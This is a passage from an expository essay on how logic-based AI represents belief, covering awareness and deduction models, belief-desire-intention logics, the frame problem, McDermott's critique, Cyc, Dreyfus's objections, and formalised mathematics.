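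The awareness condition gives the right answers because the designer supplied them. If being aware of something means having the concepts needed to think about it, the condition explains why a child who has never heard of prime numbers does not believe that 97 is prime. But Ruth can think about a closed museum, so on this reading Closed belongs in her awareness set and the condition counts her as believing it. To keep Closed out, we have to read "aware of" as something like "has worked out", and then awareness can't explain why she has not worked it out.

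*A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability* (2025) presents a logic in which explicit knowledge still requires implicit knowledge and awareness, but the two together do not guarantee it. Ruth could be aware that the museum might be closed and know it implicitly, yet not know it explicitly. This only partly solves the problem, because an agent who is aware of every proposition still knows all the consequences of its knowledge, and whoever explicitly knows something also knows that they know it.

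Halpern and Pucella review a theorem that shows how much freedom the awareness set gives. For any finite list of sentences, there is an awareness model whose agent believes exactly the sentences on the list. The model leaves no world open, so the agent implicitly believes everything, and it uses the list as the awareness set. The same theorem holds for three other repairs: listing an agent's beliefs directly, defining belief as whatever an algorithm answers "yes" to, and allowing worlds that break the laws of logic. A notation that can describe any believer is useful, but it leaves no general law connecting one belief with another, so we can't infer anything about Ruth's other beliefs from the fact that she believes one thing.

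### Incomplete rules

Konolige's deduction model represents a believer as a set of base sentences and a set of inference rules. The agent believes everything the rules can derive from the base sentences. Because the rules need not be complete, the agent need not believe every logical consequence of its beliefs. Konolige developed the model in a 1984 Stanford thesis, published as *A Deduction Model Of Belief and Its Logics*, which also includes a proof of the model's correspondence to possible-worlds models.

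Contradictions are much less harmful here. Ruth's base sentences can include both beliefs about the key, but she will believe that the moon is a box only if her rules let her infer it.

If Ruth's rules do not include modus ponens, the model gives the right answer about the museum, but she never draws conclusions in this way, so she doesn't believe that Fido is a dog. If her rules do include it, the model applies it exhaustively and she believes that the museum is closed. We want the model to allow her a few steps but not many. Konolige suggested attaching to each belief a count of the steps taken to reach it, and giving the agent a rule that stops when the count gets too high. Kaplan and Schubert object that the counts then become part of what the agent believes. Ruth would have beliefs about the number five that mean nothing to her, and some formulas in the notation would be meaningless.

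### The believer's mechanism as a parameter

Kaplan and Schubert leave the choice of mechanism open. For them, someone believes something if they can see without conscious effort that it is true, given what they have learned. Most people who can tell whether Copenhagen is north of Rome would say they had known it for a long time, even if they had never considered the question. Someone who takes a minute to establish that 97 is prime will more likely say they worked it out.

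They therefore equip each agent with a belief machine, which has the TELL and ASK operations of a knowledge base. Unlike the ideal version that Levesque and Brachman described, the machine may reject a sentence that a user tells it, and it always answers "yes" or "no" in finite time. The agent believes the sentences that get a "yes". Any program that works this way will do, including one that stores information as maps or graphs.

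One example machine stores a list of "or" statements. It answers "yes" to a question when something on the list is at least as strong as what the user asks, in a sense it can check by comparing parts. If a user tells it "today is Tuesday" and "today is not Tuesday, or the museum is closed", it answers "yes" when asked whether today is Tuesday or the museum is closed, because "today is Tuesday" is stronger than that. It answers "no" when asked whether the museum is closed, because neither stored statement is contained in the question. If a user tells it "today is Tuesday" and later "today is not Tuesday", it discards the first statement, whereas an agent in Konolige's model would believe both. But it detects a conflict only when a new sentence directly contradicts something it already answers "yes" to. If a user tells it "today is Tuesday", then "today is not Tuesday, or the museum is closed",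 then "the museum is not closed", it keeps all three, though they cannot all be true.

This machine also misses the conclusion about Fido, but another might not. A program with a semantic network for kinds of animal and a plain list for everything else would follow the link from terriers to dogs at once but miss the conclusion about the museum. Of these accounts, only Kaplan and Schubert's could explain why the two cases differ, by appealing to how the agent stores its information, but it does not specify how people store theirs.

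| Account | Does Ruth believe that the museum is closed? | What the account gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Possible worlds | yes | any limit on reasoning |
| Clusters | no, if the two premises are in different clusters | combining beliefs across clusters |
| Levesque's explicit belief | no, if a situation can make Tuesday both true and false | easy inferences such as Fido's |
| Awareness | no, if the designer leaves Closed out of her awareness set | an explanation of what she misses |
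| Konolige's deduction model | no, if her rules lack modus ponens | a natural way to stop after a few steps |
| Kaplan and Schubert's machines | depends on the machine; the example machine answers "no" | a prediction that holds for all believers |

*Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) describes the problem as one of balancing how far a logical system idealises its agents against their logical abilities. If so, logic can model how beliefs lead to further beliefs, but only after someone has established the believer's logical abilities by other means.

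### Degrees of belief

Ruth may not be certain of either premise. Many researchers represent uncertain belief with numbers between 0 and 1 that obey the laws of probability. Suppose she is 90 per cent sure that today is Tuesday, and 90 per cent sure that if it is Tuesday the museum is closed. The laws then guarantee only that she is at least 80 per cent sure that the museum is closed, because the two 10 per cent chances of error can add up. If we count as beliefs everything she is at least 85 per cent sure of, she can believe both premises without believing what follows from them.

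This is a good reason for a careful person not to believe every consequence of a long chain of beliefs, but it does not explain Ruth's case. The laws of probability still require full confidence in every tautology, and at least as much confidence in a conclusion as in any single premise that entails it. So a probabilistic believer who is certain of the rules of chess must also be certain of White's forced win.

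Adding probabilities also restricts the choice of repairs. The probabilities of the open worlds must add up to 1, which rules out the trick of leaving none open. Halpern and Pucella show that the four repairs covered by their theorem are no longer equally expressive once probabilities are added.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many researchers had hoped that logics with retractable conclusions would provide a general way to reason about uncertainty, but by the end of the 1980s probabilistic methods were clearly preferable in many applications.

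### Predicting a belief by running one's own engine

We often work out what other people believe without any theory of how they reason. In Kaplan and Schubert's example, an observer knows that Mary sees dark clouds and hears thunder. The observer would expect rain in her place, and so concludes that Mary expects rain. Kaplan and Schubert call this simulative reasoning, and a program with a belief machine can do it in a few lines of code. The program starts a fresh copy of its own machine, TELLs it the sentences that the program knows Mary believes, and ASKs it about another sentence. If the answer is "yes", the program concludes that Mary believes that sentence too.

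The difficulty is that Mary has learned many things that the observer doesn't know about. Kaplan and Schubert prove that the method never goes wrong if everyone has the same kind of machine and that machine meets three conditions:

- Closure: telling the machine something that it already believes does not change what it believes.
- Finite basis: any set of beliefs that the machine can reach, it can also reach from its starting state by hearing a finite list of sentences without having to give anything up.
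- Commutativity: the order of such a list makes no difference.

The proof starts from the second condition, that some list of sentences would give a fresh machine exactly Mary's beliefs. Closure ensures that adding the sentences we know she believes to the end of this list doesn't change the machine's beliefs, and commutativity lets us move those sentences to the front. After hearing only them, the machine is in the same state as our simulation, so it believes whatever the simulation believes. Hearing the rest of the list never makes it give up a belief, so Mary believes those things too.

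Each of the following reasoners breaks at least one condition, so simulation gives false results. Omar can apply modus ponens once without effort, but not twice. He believes that it is Tuesday, that if it is Tuesday the museum is closed, and that if the museum is closed Ruth's trip is wasted. He therefore believes that the museum is closed, which takes one step, but not that the trip is wasted, which takes two. Suppose we know only his beliefs that the museum is closed and that, if so, the trip is wasted. Our own machine concludes from these in one step that the trip is wasted, and we credit Omar with a belief he does not have. His machine violates closure, since telling him that the museum is closed, which he already believes, would let him conclude that the trip is wasted.

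Default reasoning causes a different failure, because we simulate Mary using only the beliefs we know she has. A machine given only the fact that Tweety is a bird may conclude that Tweety can fly. If Mary also knows that Tweety is a penguin, the simulation is wrong about her. The same thing happens with beliefs about one's own ignorance. Suppose the machine reports "I don't believe that the café is open" whenever it has not been told that the café is open. If we know only that Mary believes it is Tuesday, and simulate her with that sentence, the machine will give this report and we will conclude that Mary believes it of herself. We will be wrong if she telephoned the café an hour ago and learned that it was open.

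Haas had proposed a version that does not need closure, but it does require knowing that the other person has begun to consider the question. If Omar is already wondering whether the trip is wasted, and we can prove from his beliefs that it is, we may conclude that he believes it is.

People's minds differ, but Kaplan and Schubert consider treating them as identical machines a reasonable first approximation. Kaplan and Schubert recommend Chalupsky and Shapiro's approach for cases where believer and observer are merely similar. In that approach, a program accepts the results of its simulation by default and gives them up when it learns otherwise. We seem to do much the same when we find that a friend has not noticed something obvious.

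### Wanting what follows

McCarthy's advice taker needed a goal as well as information before it would act. Later logicians added separate operators for wants and intentions to the one for belief, and called the results belief-desire-intention logics. They followed the philosopher Michael Bratman, who argued that an intention is more than a strong desire, because it commits a person to a course of action and shapes their later plans.

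Singh, Rao and Georgeff's *Formal Methods in DAI* defines belief, desire and intention with three separate sets of possibilities. An agent believes what is true in every state it considers possible, and desires what is true in every state in a second set. The third set contains the courses of events the agent has selected, and the agent intends whatever eventually happens in all of them. Because each attitude has its own set, the man in their example can, without contradiction, want to win the lottery and intend to buy a ticket but not believe that he will win.

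The argument about Ruth and the museum applies to each set separately. If the man wins the lottery in every state that satisfies his desires, then "he wins the lottery or catches flu" is also true in every such state, so the logic makes that one of his desires. Conflicting desires cause a worse problem. If a child wants to eat the last slice of cake and also wants her sister to have it, no state satisfies her desires, so by the definition she wants everything, including not to have any cake. Singh, Rao and Georgeff avoid this by assuming that desires are consistent, which they call a great simplification. They note that philosophers allow desires to conflict and treat them as inputs to deliberation. The agent's goals are the consistent, achievable desires that it chooses.

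### The patient and the dentist

A patient intends to have a tooth filled and believes that this will hurt, but she does not intend to be in pain. She would accept a painless method if the dentist offered one, and she would not seek pain if the filling didn't hurt. A logic in which agents intend everything they believe their intentions will bring about wrongly implies that she intends the pain. Researchers call this the side-effect problem.

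In 1990 Philip Cohen and Levesque defined an intention as a kind of goal that the agent keeps until it believes the goal is achieved or impossible. In their theory, an agent chooses only among possibilities that it believes could come about. Since the patient believes that a filling hurts, every possibility she chooses in which she has the filling also contains the pain, so pain is one of her goals. But it is not an intention, because she would drop it as soon as she came to believe that fillings can be painless. If she will always believe that fillings hurt, however, the definition implies that she intends the pain.

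Singh, Rao and Georgeff also criticise the theory for making persistence with an intention sufficient for success. Someone who keeps trying to open a safe without knowing the combination may never open it. Singh, Rao and Georgeff treat commitment as a rule about how intentions change, which requires an agent to keep to the courses of events it has already selected while all goes well.

Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff's own logics deal with the side effect by letting the agent select a course of events that it does not believe possible. For the patient, three courses are enough:

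| Course of events | Filling | Pain | Possible, as she believes | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | no | no | yes |
| 3 | no | no | yes | no |

She believes that only courses 1 and 3 are possible, and on both, if she has a filling, she has pain. So she believes that the filling will hurt. She has selected courses 1 and 2. Both include the filling, so she intends it, but only one includes pain, so she does not intend the pain. Her intention is consistent with her beliefs because course 1 belongs to both sets.

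The device blocks only inferences that depend on her beliefs. Whatever follows from her intention by logic alone is true on every selected course, so she still intends that either the tooth be filled or the house burn down. If the designer builds the model so that pain accompanies fillings in every course of events, there is no course 2 to select, and she intends the pain as well.

It also blocks too much. The patient believes that she can't have a filling without going to the dentist. If "going to the dentist" replaces "pain" in the table, she intends to have the filling without intending to go. But someone who is serious about having a filling does intend to go, or at least ought to. The beliefs "if I have a filling, I will be in pain" and "if I have a filling, I will go to the dentist" have the same form, and nothing in the table distinguishes a means from a side effect. To tell them apart,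 a system needs a record of its plan that includes the trip, but not the pain, as a step towards the filling.

Storing intentions as explicit sentences would make such a record possible and stop the agent from intending every logical consequence of what it intends. But Singh, Rao and Georgeff point out that such approaches do not naturally support inferences from one attitude to another. Someone must therefore write a rule for each connection, such as that an agent should not intend what it believes to be impossible.

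### Cognitive calculi

Selmer Bringsjord's group at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, the RAIR Lab, writes the rules of inference explicitly. The lab's *Cognitive Calculi* explains how to turn an ordinary logic into what the group calls a cognitive calculus. The designer adds operators for mental verbs, such as knowing, believing, perceiving, deciding, desiring and communicating. The designer then removes the theory of truth, including possible worlds, and adds inference schemata, which are general patterns for deriving one formula from others. The schemata that contain "believes" determine what it means in the calculus.

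Without possible worlds, the definition no longer makes agents omniscient, because an agent knows only what some schema lets us derive that it knows. A designer can still choose omniscience by adopting a schema, offered by the group as an option, under which an agent knows whatever is provable from what it knows. With that schema, Ruth knows that the museum is closed, and the chess programs are right not to play. Without it, the calculus needs some other schema to derive that a person who knows that Fido is a terrier and that terriers are dogs also knows that Fido is a dog.

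## How much of what people believe can be written as formulas?

All of these logics need somebody to supply the beliefs. Ruth's beliefs about the museum took two short formulas, but nobody has written down most of what people believe about dough, string or wet floors. McCarthy (1986), in *Generality in Artificial Intelligence*, admitted that no one knew how to make a general database of common sense that any program could use. Researchers have been trying to build one since the 1970s, and whether they can is an empirical question.

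### Naive physics

In the "Naive Physics Manifesto" (1978), Patrick Hayes proposed that AI researchers write down what ordinary people know about the physical world. As Davis describes the plan in *The Naive Physics Perplex* (1998), the formulas would cover all everyday physical phenomena in reasonable detail and in a single framework, preferably first-order logic. They would also state many facts about each concept, because a few facts do not determine what a symbol means. Each member of a committee would take a cluster of related concepts, such as liquids or support, and the committee would meet now and then to fit the results together. Programs would come later, because Hayes feared that people would treat a working program as proof that its formulas were right, although programmers often distort a description to make it run fast enough.

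The committee never met. Twenty years later Davis, who had written a formal theory of cutting solid objects, could think of no more than a dozen researchers who had done this kind of work. The project was large and people had other things to do, but they also had trouble deciding which formulas to write.

A designer can write the belief that "the thinner you roll the dough, the more cookies you get" directly as a formula, or derive it from more general beliefs: rolling does not change the dough's volume, volume is area times average thickness, and a larger area usually has room for more cookies. It is unclear which of these a baker believes. A child may learn only the rule about dough. An adult who also sees why books cover more of a table when they lie flat seems to have grasped something more general, but might never put it in terms of volume. The meaning of an ordinary word can also be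 unclear. Hayes once spent two hours debating whether a picture hanging on the wall of a room is "in" the room.

The choice is harder because "believes" has several meanings. It may mean that someone would say something unprompted, agree if asked, agree after a long series of questions, or act in a way that the belief best explains. Each meaning gives a different list of formulas, and some of the lists may be inconsistent. Hayes held that naive physics excludes Newton's first law, by which a moving object keeps moving unless a force acts on it. Yet Galileo argued for the law from everyday experiences, so people may remember experiences that support a law they would deny.

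Davis therefore recommended that researchers instead choose a "microworld", a small range of physical behaviour, and write a theory that justifies the conclusions people find obvious about it. The theory need not match anything in people's heads. This makes the work manageable, but the theory is no longer a record of what people believe. For example, formulas about volume and area could yield all of a child's answers about dough even if the child believed none of the formulas.

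### What an action leaves unchanged

Even a small microworld has to describe change. In 1969 McCarthy and Hayes noticed that describing what an action does is not enough. Suppose a robot opens a door in a room with a lit lamp:

| Formula | Reading |
|---|---|
| ¬Open(door1, 0) | At time 0, door 1 is not open. |
| Lit(lamp, 0) | At time 0, the lamp is lit. |
| Pull(door1, 0) | At time 0, the robot pulls door 1 open. |
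| ∀t (Pull(door1, t) → Open(door1, t + 1)) | Whenever the robot pulls door 1 open, it is open one moment later. |

These formulas entail Open(door1, 1). They do not entail Lit(lamp, 1), because all four are true on some interpretations where the lamp goes out as the door opens. The designer can add a formula stating that pulling the door leaves the lamp lit, but will then need a similar formula for each other pair of an action and a fact it leaves unchanged. With 100 actions and 1,000 facts that can change, this could take nearly 100,000 formulas. The difficulty of representing what actions leave unchanged without so many formulas is called the frame problem.

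The best-known solution, due to the logician Ray Reiter, is to write one formula for each changeable fact, listing everything that can affect it:

∀t (Lit(lamp, t + 1) ↔ (SwitchOn(lamp, t) ∨ (Lit(lamp, t) ∧ ¬SwitchOff(lamp, t))))

In words, the lamp is lit at the next moment if and only if someone switches it on now, or it is lit now and nobody switches it off. The lamp was lit at time 0. If pulling the door was the only action then, nobody switched the lamp off, so it is still lit at time 1. This formula replaces a hundred others without mentioning doors, so 1,000 of these "successor state axioms" replace the 100,000.

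But the list of causes has to be complete. This axiom implies that a lamp never goes out because its bulb fails. People expect a lamp to stay lit without believing that only the switch could put it out.

A rival approach tries to capture that expectation directly, with a logic that assumes as little change as the formulas allow. Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott found a simple story that the early versions could not handle. Someone has a loaded gun, waits a while, and then fires it at Fred, and we conclude that Fred dies. But the formulas also allow the gun to become unloaded during the wait, so that Fred lives. Each version of events contains one change, so minimizing change does not favor the one we expect. McCarthy, in *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (1986), reported that his group had already produced two formalisms that solved the problem by giving suitable priority to earlier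 events.

### Which beliefs matter now

Philosophers took up the frame problem as a broader question about relevance. In *Cognitive Wheels* (1984), Daniel Dennett imagined a robot whose spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The robot pulls out the wagon that holds the battery, but the bomb is on the wagon too. The robot knew this, but had not worked out that the bomb would come along. Its designers build a second robot that deduces the consequences of its plans. The bomb goes off just after this robot has proved that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. A third robot, built to ignore irrelevant consequences, is still identifying thousands of them when its bomb explodes.

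Reiter's axioms do not help with this, because the robots have all the right formulas but lack a way to find the few that matter without looking at the rest. Fodor thought this problem was very deep, since almost any belief can turn out to bear on any other. He also pointed out that what counts as a change depends on which predicates a designer chooses. He defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his fridge is switched on, so switching on the fridge turns every particle in the universe into a fridgeon. We would never bother to keep track of this, but logically *Fridgeon* is as good a predicate as *Lit*.

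Logicians have largely solved the technical version of the frame problem, which was an obstacle to writing the content of beliefs as formulas. The same formulas don't help with the philosophers' version, which is an obstacle to the claim that formal inference can capture how people reason from their beliefs.

### McDermott changes sides

McDermott had been a logicist too, but published an attack on the programme in 1987 under the title "A Critique of Pure Reason". The argument against it runs roughly as follows:

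1. Intelligent programs need a great deal of knowledge, and must represent it somehow.
2. Logicists want to write this knowledge down before deciding how any program will use it.
3. Without a program to test, the only check on the formulas is whether the conclusions people draw from such knowledge follow from them.
4. This check works only if a large part of human reasoning is deductive.
5. Not much of it is.

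If we find an empty soda cup, we might infer that someone drank the soda. The formulas that describe the cup do not entail this, because someone could have poured the soda away. McDermott also denied that people prove their plans will work. He concluded, pessimistically, that researchers could not put off programming until they had written the knowledge down.

The journal *Computational Intelligence* printed several replies to McDermott. In *On McDermott's First Critique*, Israel (1987) compared him to a disillusioned Communist who becomes fiercer than any born conservative, but thought him too reasonable to fit the comparison perfectly. Israel wanted to settle first what logicism is.

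Doyle (1987), in *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology*, agreed with McDermott that most reasoning is not deductive but thought he had drawn the wrong conclusion. Doyle argued that reasoning is an action, so we should ask whether each step is sensible given what the agent wants. Most deductions are not sensible, because most of what follows from our beliefs is useless to us. Two agents with exactly the same beliefs may be "competent or comatose" depending on their motivations. Researchers can therefore still write things down before they program, provided that they include preferences and plans as well as facts.

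McCarthy defended deduction more directly in his notes on McDermott. He granted that getting from the cup to its cause takes something besides deduction, but insisted that deduction is essential too. He suggested that people may similarly do something very like proving that a plan works within a simplified model of a situation, and use other kinds of reasoning to convince themselves that the model fits. He also bet that anyone who devised another way to express general common sense would end up reintroducing most of logic.

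McDermott's argument weakens the inference claim more than the content claim. The fact that people do not deduce "someone drank the soda" is no reason to think it can't be written as a formula. But if the argument is right, the designer loses the main way of checking whether a set of formulas is the right one, which was the problem in the cookie example.

Hewitt (1986), in *Metacritique of Mcdermott's Critique of Pure Reason*, thought McDermott had missed the worst problem: real bodies of knowledge contradict themselves. For example, the engineers, regulators and critics of a nuclear power plant will have many small theories about it, and we can deduce from one that the plant is safe on a given day and from another that it is not. Deduction works well inside each theory, but only debate and negotiation can settle a conflict between them. Hewitt doubted that anyone could write one consistent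 set of axioms even for a single physical object.

### Forty years of Cyc

Douglas Lenat started Cyc, the largest attempt to write down common sense, in July 1984 at a research consortium in Austin, Texas. *He Taught AI the Facts of Life* (Stanford Magazine, 2023) reports that Lenat loved to tell how a 1980s program had diagnosed his Chevy with measles. Cyc was meant to supply the common sense that such programs lacked. Its staff wrote assertions by hand in CycL, a language based on the predicate calculus. They concentrated on facts that reference books leave out because everyone already knows them. Lenat (1995) gives as examples that you have to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter but half a table is not a table.

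General rules saved much of the work of writing formulas. If Cyc has 10,000 kinds of living thing, stating for every pair that they have no members in common (that no mouse is a moose, for example) would take almost fifty million formulas. One rule can replace them: two kinds have no members in common unless the knowledge base classifies one as a kind of the other.

Other beliefs were harder to write as formulas because they have exceptions. "Cats have four legs" is false of a cat that has lost one. In a *Nautilus* article quoted in Afflictor's *Unfortunately, Not All Facts Are So Clear-Cut*, the writer David Auerbach describes how specifying exceptions as well as rules became a growing burden. Lenat's estimates of how much Cyc needed grew accordingly. WIRED's *CYC-O*, an interview from before 1997, reports that Lenat first thought a million rules would be enough, then two million, then four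 million. He explained that "we drastically underestimated how ambiguous humans are" and expected to need another 20 to 40 million pieces of common knowledge over the next decade. Auerbach reported that more than 25 years into the project, Cyc had 5 million assertions and Lenat thought it needed 100 million to reason like a human.

Cyc deals with contradictions much as Hewitt suggested, by dividing its assertions into "microtheories". Cycorp, the company that develops Cyc, explains in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that each microtheory has to be consistent, but the whole does not. A microtheory can even hold all and only the beliefs of one person, so that a user can see what it would be reasonable for that person to conclude. Doug Foxvog, a former Cycorp employee, adds in the online discussion of Sowa's *Doug Lenat, the Cyc Project, and Permion Inc* (2026) that users choose which microtheories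 a project draws on, for instance whether space is flat or curved. There are also microtheories for works of fiction. Foxvog complains that Cycorp later moved facts such as that Bilbo Baggins is a hobbit into the base that all microtheories share, although he is not a hobbit in every possible world.

Cyc can also make inferences that are not deductive. In Cycorp's example, a car is stopped at a green light, and Cyc might infer that the driver is distracted or the car has broken down. McDermott's soda cup example requires the same kind of reasoning.

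Some organisations have used the system. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a project with the Cleveland Clinic to find patients for clinical studies. Doctors could type requests in ordinary English, and the system was meant to give the reasons for each selection. Cycorp now markets products for hospital operations and supply chains.

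The harshest published verdict on the project is Liu's essay *Cyc*, which Liu describes as an obituary. By Liu's count, Cyc took 200 million dollars and 2,000 person-years to produce 30 million rules, and there is still no evidence that it has general intelligence. Researchers outside the company made little use of Cyc, and it never competed on public benchmarks, so the evidence in its favour is also thin.

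Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025), in *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI*, are more sympathetic. They report on a workshop of more than 50 researchers, who still want a large body of knowledge that people can inspect and verify. Cyc does not meet this need, partly because Cycorp restricts access to it. In 1995 Lenat asked how far users would get with something simpler that lacked everyday common sense, and Chaudhri and colleagues think the question remains open. They grant that large language models do very well on tasks that require knowledge of the world. But the models' knowledge is mostly implicit, and it is hard to guarantee when they will use it.

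Cyc's millions of assertions are good evidence that people can write down a great many commonsense beliefs one at a time, but much weaker evidence that anyone could write down all the necessary ones, because the estimate of how many were needed kept growing. Even Chaudhri and colleagues list basic problems that current theories do not handle, such as distinguishing the sense of "contains" in "the bottle contains wine" from that in "the wine contains alcohol".

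### A belief that nobody stored

A formula can be missing even when the designer has left nothing out. In a 1977 review of Fodor's *The Language of Thought*, Dennett recalls a chess programmer's remark that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was useful for predicting how the program would play, but nothing in the program corresponded to it.

Suppose a chess program prefers positions in which its pieces can reach more squares. The queen cannot move at all at the start of a game, but in the open it can reach more squares than any other piece, so the program will tend to bring its queen out early. We could say that the program wants its queen out early, but nothing in its code or memory represents that want.

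Fodor replied in *Psychosemantics* (1987) that a thinker must store the contents of its thoughts, but need not store the rules that take it from one thought to the next. The chess program stores the positions it considers, but its tendency to move its queen early is a fact about how it gets from one position to another, so that tendency need not be stored. Lewis Carroll had shown in 1895 that some rules must work without being stored. If a reasoner could use modus ponens only after storing it as a sentence, it would need another rule to apply that sentence, and so on forever.

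Fodor defends the theory by denying that the program literally wants to get its queen out early. This seems reasonable, because nobody can change how the program plays by telling it that early queen moves are a mistake, whereas Nilsson's box-painting robot has stored formulas that can be changed by telling it things. An observer can still write a formula for the program's tendency, so the claim that formulas can capture the content of attitudes still stands. But we can't assume that whenever we ascribe an attitude to a system, we will find a matching formula inside it.

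### Skill and background

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of symbolic AI, doubted that everything people believe can be written as formulas. In *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992), he holds that common sense rests on a background of know-how, meaning skills for dealing with things and people. To give a computer this background, designers would have to turn it, along with a person's interests, feelings and bodily capacities, into "a huge and complex belief system", a task he considered hopeless.

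The argument for this view comes from Dreyfus's brother Stuart, who gave an account of how people learn. Beginners at chess follow rules about features that anyone can pick out, such as which pieces each side has left. With experience they start to see a weakness on the king's side, and later what the whole position requires. A grandmaster looks at the board and the right move comes to mind. Dreyfus compares insisting that the grandmaster still follows the beginner's rules unconsciously to claiming that, because we learned to ride a bicycle with training wheels, we must now be using invisible ones.

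Newell and Simon defended their view by arguing that nobody had a rival explanation of how intelligent behaviour comes about. Dreyfus answered that neural networks provided one, since they learn suitable responses from examples without being given rules. The success of language models has made this answer much stronger than it was in 1992, because it shows that intelligent behaviour does not require hand-written facts and rules. It does not settle whether people's background understanding consists of beliefs that someone could state.

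Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued in *Knowing How* (2001) that know-how is a kind of knowledge of facts. On their view, Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle if there is some way of riding that she knows to be a way for her to ride. Writing K for "Hannah knows that", we get a formula of the same form as Moore's formula for knowing what Mike's number is:

∃w K(WayToRide(hannah, w))

They add that Hannah must think of this way of riding in a practical manner, and not just as "the way that my instructor is demonstrating". Dreyfus thinks no one can write down this practical manner. The formula correctly attributes the knowledge to Hannah, but a robot that stored the same formula about itself would still be unable to ride.

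Logic can express some things that we find hard to put into words. Most people know roughly how a screw is shaped and why the shape matters, but few could describe it without technical terms. Davis points out that formulas can refer to points, distances and regions, and so can describe shapes for which English has no words. In his view, nearly all explicit representations of space in AI systems can be translated into first-order logic, but a neural network's state does not translate well. Logic could therefore capture some of what Dreyfus counts as background. It is hard to tell how much of that background is knowledge of such facts, because the people who have it cannot tell us.

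### Where formulas do express the belief

Mathematics is much more favourable to the content claim. Mathematicians define their terms exactly and do not accept rules with unstated exceptions. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no two positive whole numbers raised to the same power above 2 add up to another whole number raised to that power. For whole numbers, this becomes:

∀a ∀b ∀c ∀n ((a > 0 ∧ b > 0 ∧ c > 0 ∧ n > 2) → aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ)

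Someone who believes the theorem believes what this formula expresses, and it is hard to name anything that the translation loses.

Proofs can be formal too. A proof checker is a program that confirms that each step of a formal proof follows from earlier steps by the rules of a logic. Until recently, formal proofs were so laborious to write that few long ones existed. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to its *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), dozens of AI agents wrote the proof in 11 days under one researcher. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups, in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*. The human proof is about 15,000 pages long. Axiom reports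 that dozens of agents directed by its staff finished in 24 days and found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

The checker guarantees that the formal statement is a theorem, but not that it means what its author intended. Anyone who has learned the notation can check the statement of Fermat's theorem in a minute. The statement of the classification is harder to check. It says that every finite simple group belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, so it depends on definitions of all of them. If the definition of one family mistakenly included every finite simple group, the theorem would be trivial and the checker would still accept a proof. The family's name would not reveal the mistake. McDermott had warned of a similar problem in AI programs, where a well-chosen name can make readers see more meaning in a symbol than the formulas give it.

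Small conventions can also give a formula a meaning its author did not intend. In Lean, a widely used proof checker, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0. A formula a − b = 0, written to mean that a and b are equal, is therefore also true whenever a is smaller than b.

Such mistakes are common. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025), Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh examined a standard collection of competition problems, each stated both in English and formally, and found that the two versions did not match for more than half of the problems. They also tested whether AI systems could read a problem in English, state it formally and prove it, counting a proof only if it was of the original problem. The best result was about 36 per cent, which rose to 70 per cent after they corrected the collection.

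Guoxin Chen and colleagues, in *ReForm* (2025), had experts judge whether 859 formal statements kept the meaning of the mathematical statements they translated. Even translations written by human experts changed the meaning in up to 38.5 per cent of cases. Chen and colleagues train a language model to check and correct its own translations while it produces them. This makes errors rarer, but the check is still a judgement rather than a proof. A proof checker can compare one formula with another, but it can't compare a formula with what the mathematician meant.

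## What makes a stored formula about anything?

An inference engine is no better placed than a proof checker to tell what the author of a formula meant. Nilsson conceded this about machines like the box-painting robot. Its designer might give it the formula ∀x (Box(x) → Green(x)), meaning that all boxes are green. But the names *Box* and *Green* are reminders only for the designer. The machine would behave in the same way with this formula instead:

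∀x (G011(x) → G023(x))

Nilsson thought that having the formula does not by itself justify saying that the machine believes all boxes are green. Anyone who says this has to explain what connects the symbol *Box*, or G011, with boxes.

### Names that mislead programmers

A researcher who names a program's main loop UNDERSTAND assumes that the loop understands instead of showing it. McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, called such labels "wishful mnemonics" and thought they misled the researcher more than anyone else. In a passage that Mitchell (2021) quotes in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, he proposed renaming the loop G0034 and then trying to convince somebody that G0034 implements some part of understanding.

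G0034 looks like the output of *gensym*, a function in the programming language Lisp that makes up a new, arbitrary symbol. In a message to a web standards mailing list, Patrick Hayes (2001) reported that AI researchers use the term "Gensym fallacy" for the mistake of thinking that a meaningful name gives a symbol its meaning.

We can try the cure on the Tweety example by replacing *tweety* with G1, *Canary* with G2, *Bird* with G3 and so on throughout the six formulas. Forward chaining still derives five new formulas by the same steps, so the program doesn't use whatever connects the formulas with birds. Someone who has never seen the old names can learn from the renamed formulas that G1 is a G2 and that every G2 is a G3, but not that they concern birds.

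### The interpretation in the designer's mind

Nilsson's own explanation relies on the intended interpretation, which the designer invents as a guess about the world. All the formulas are true on this interpretation, which makes it a model of them, but they usually have other models too. Nilsson thought it important that the designer have the intended model firmly in mind, even if nobody writes it down. On this view, a machine knows something about the world in the sense that its formulas have only certain models, which together are the designer's best guess at how the world is.

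Philosophers call the property of being about something intentionality. On Nilsson's account, a stored formula has derived intentionality, because what it is about depends on what the designer has in mind. The designer's thoughts presumably have original intentionality, which doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation. Derived intentionality is enough for the content claim, but the possession claim seems to require more, because a person's beliefs are about things whether or not anyone interprets them.

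Birnbaum quotes a proposal from Hayes that the formulas themselves could determine what their symbols mean, without the designer. On this proposal, a symbol means a certain concept if, in every model of the whole set of formulas, it stands for something we would accept as an example of that concept. With enough formulas about boxes, perhaps the symbol for a box could stand only for boxes.

### Boxes and multiples of six

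Suppose that in the robot's warehouse everything with any blue on it is a box, and every box has some green on it. The designer stores three formulas:

∀x (Blue(x) → Box(x))

∀x (Box(x) → Green(x))

Blue(G17)

They are true of the warehouse, but they are also true of whole numbers:
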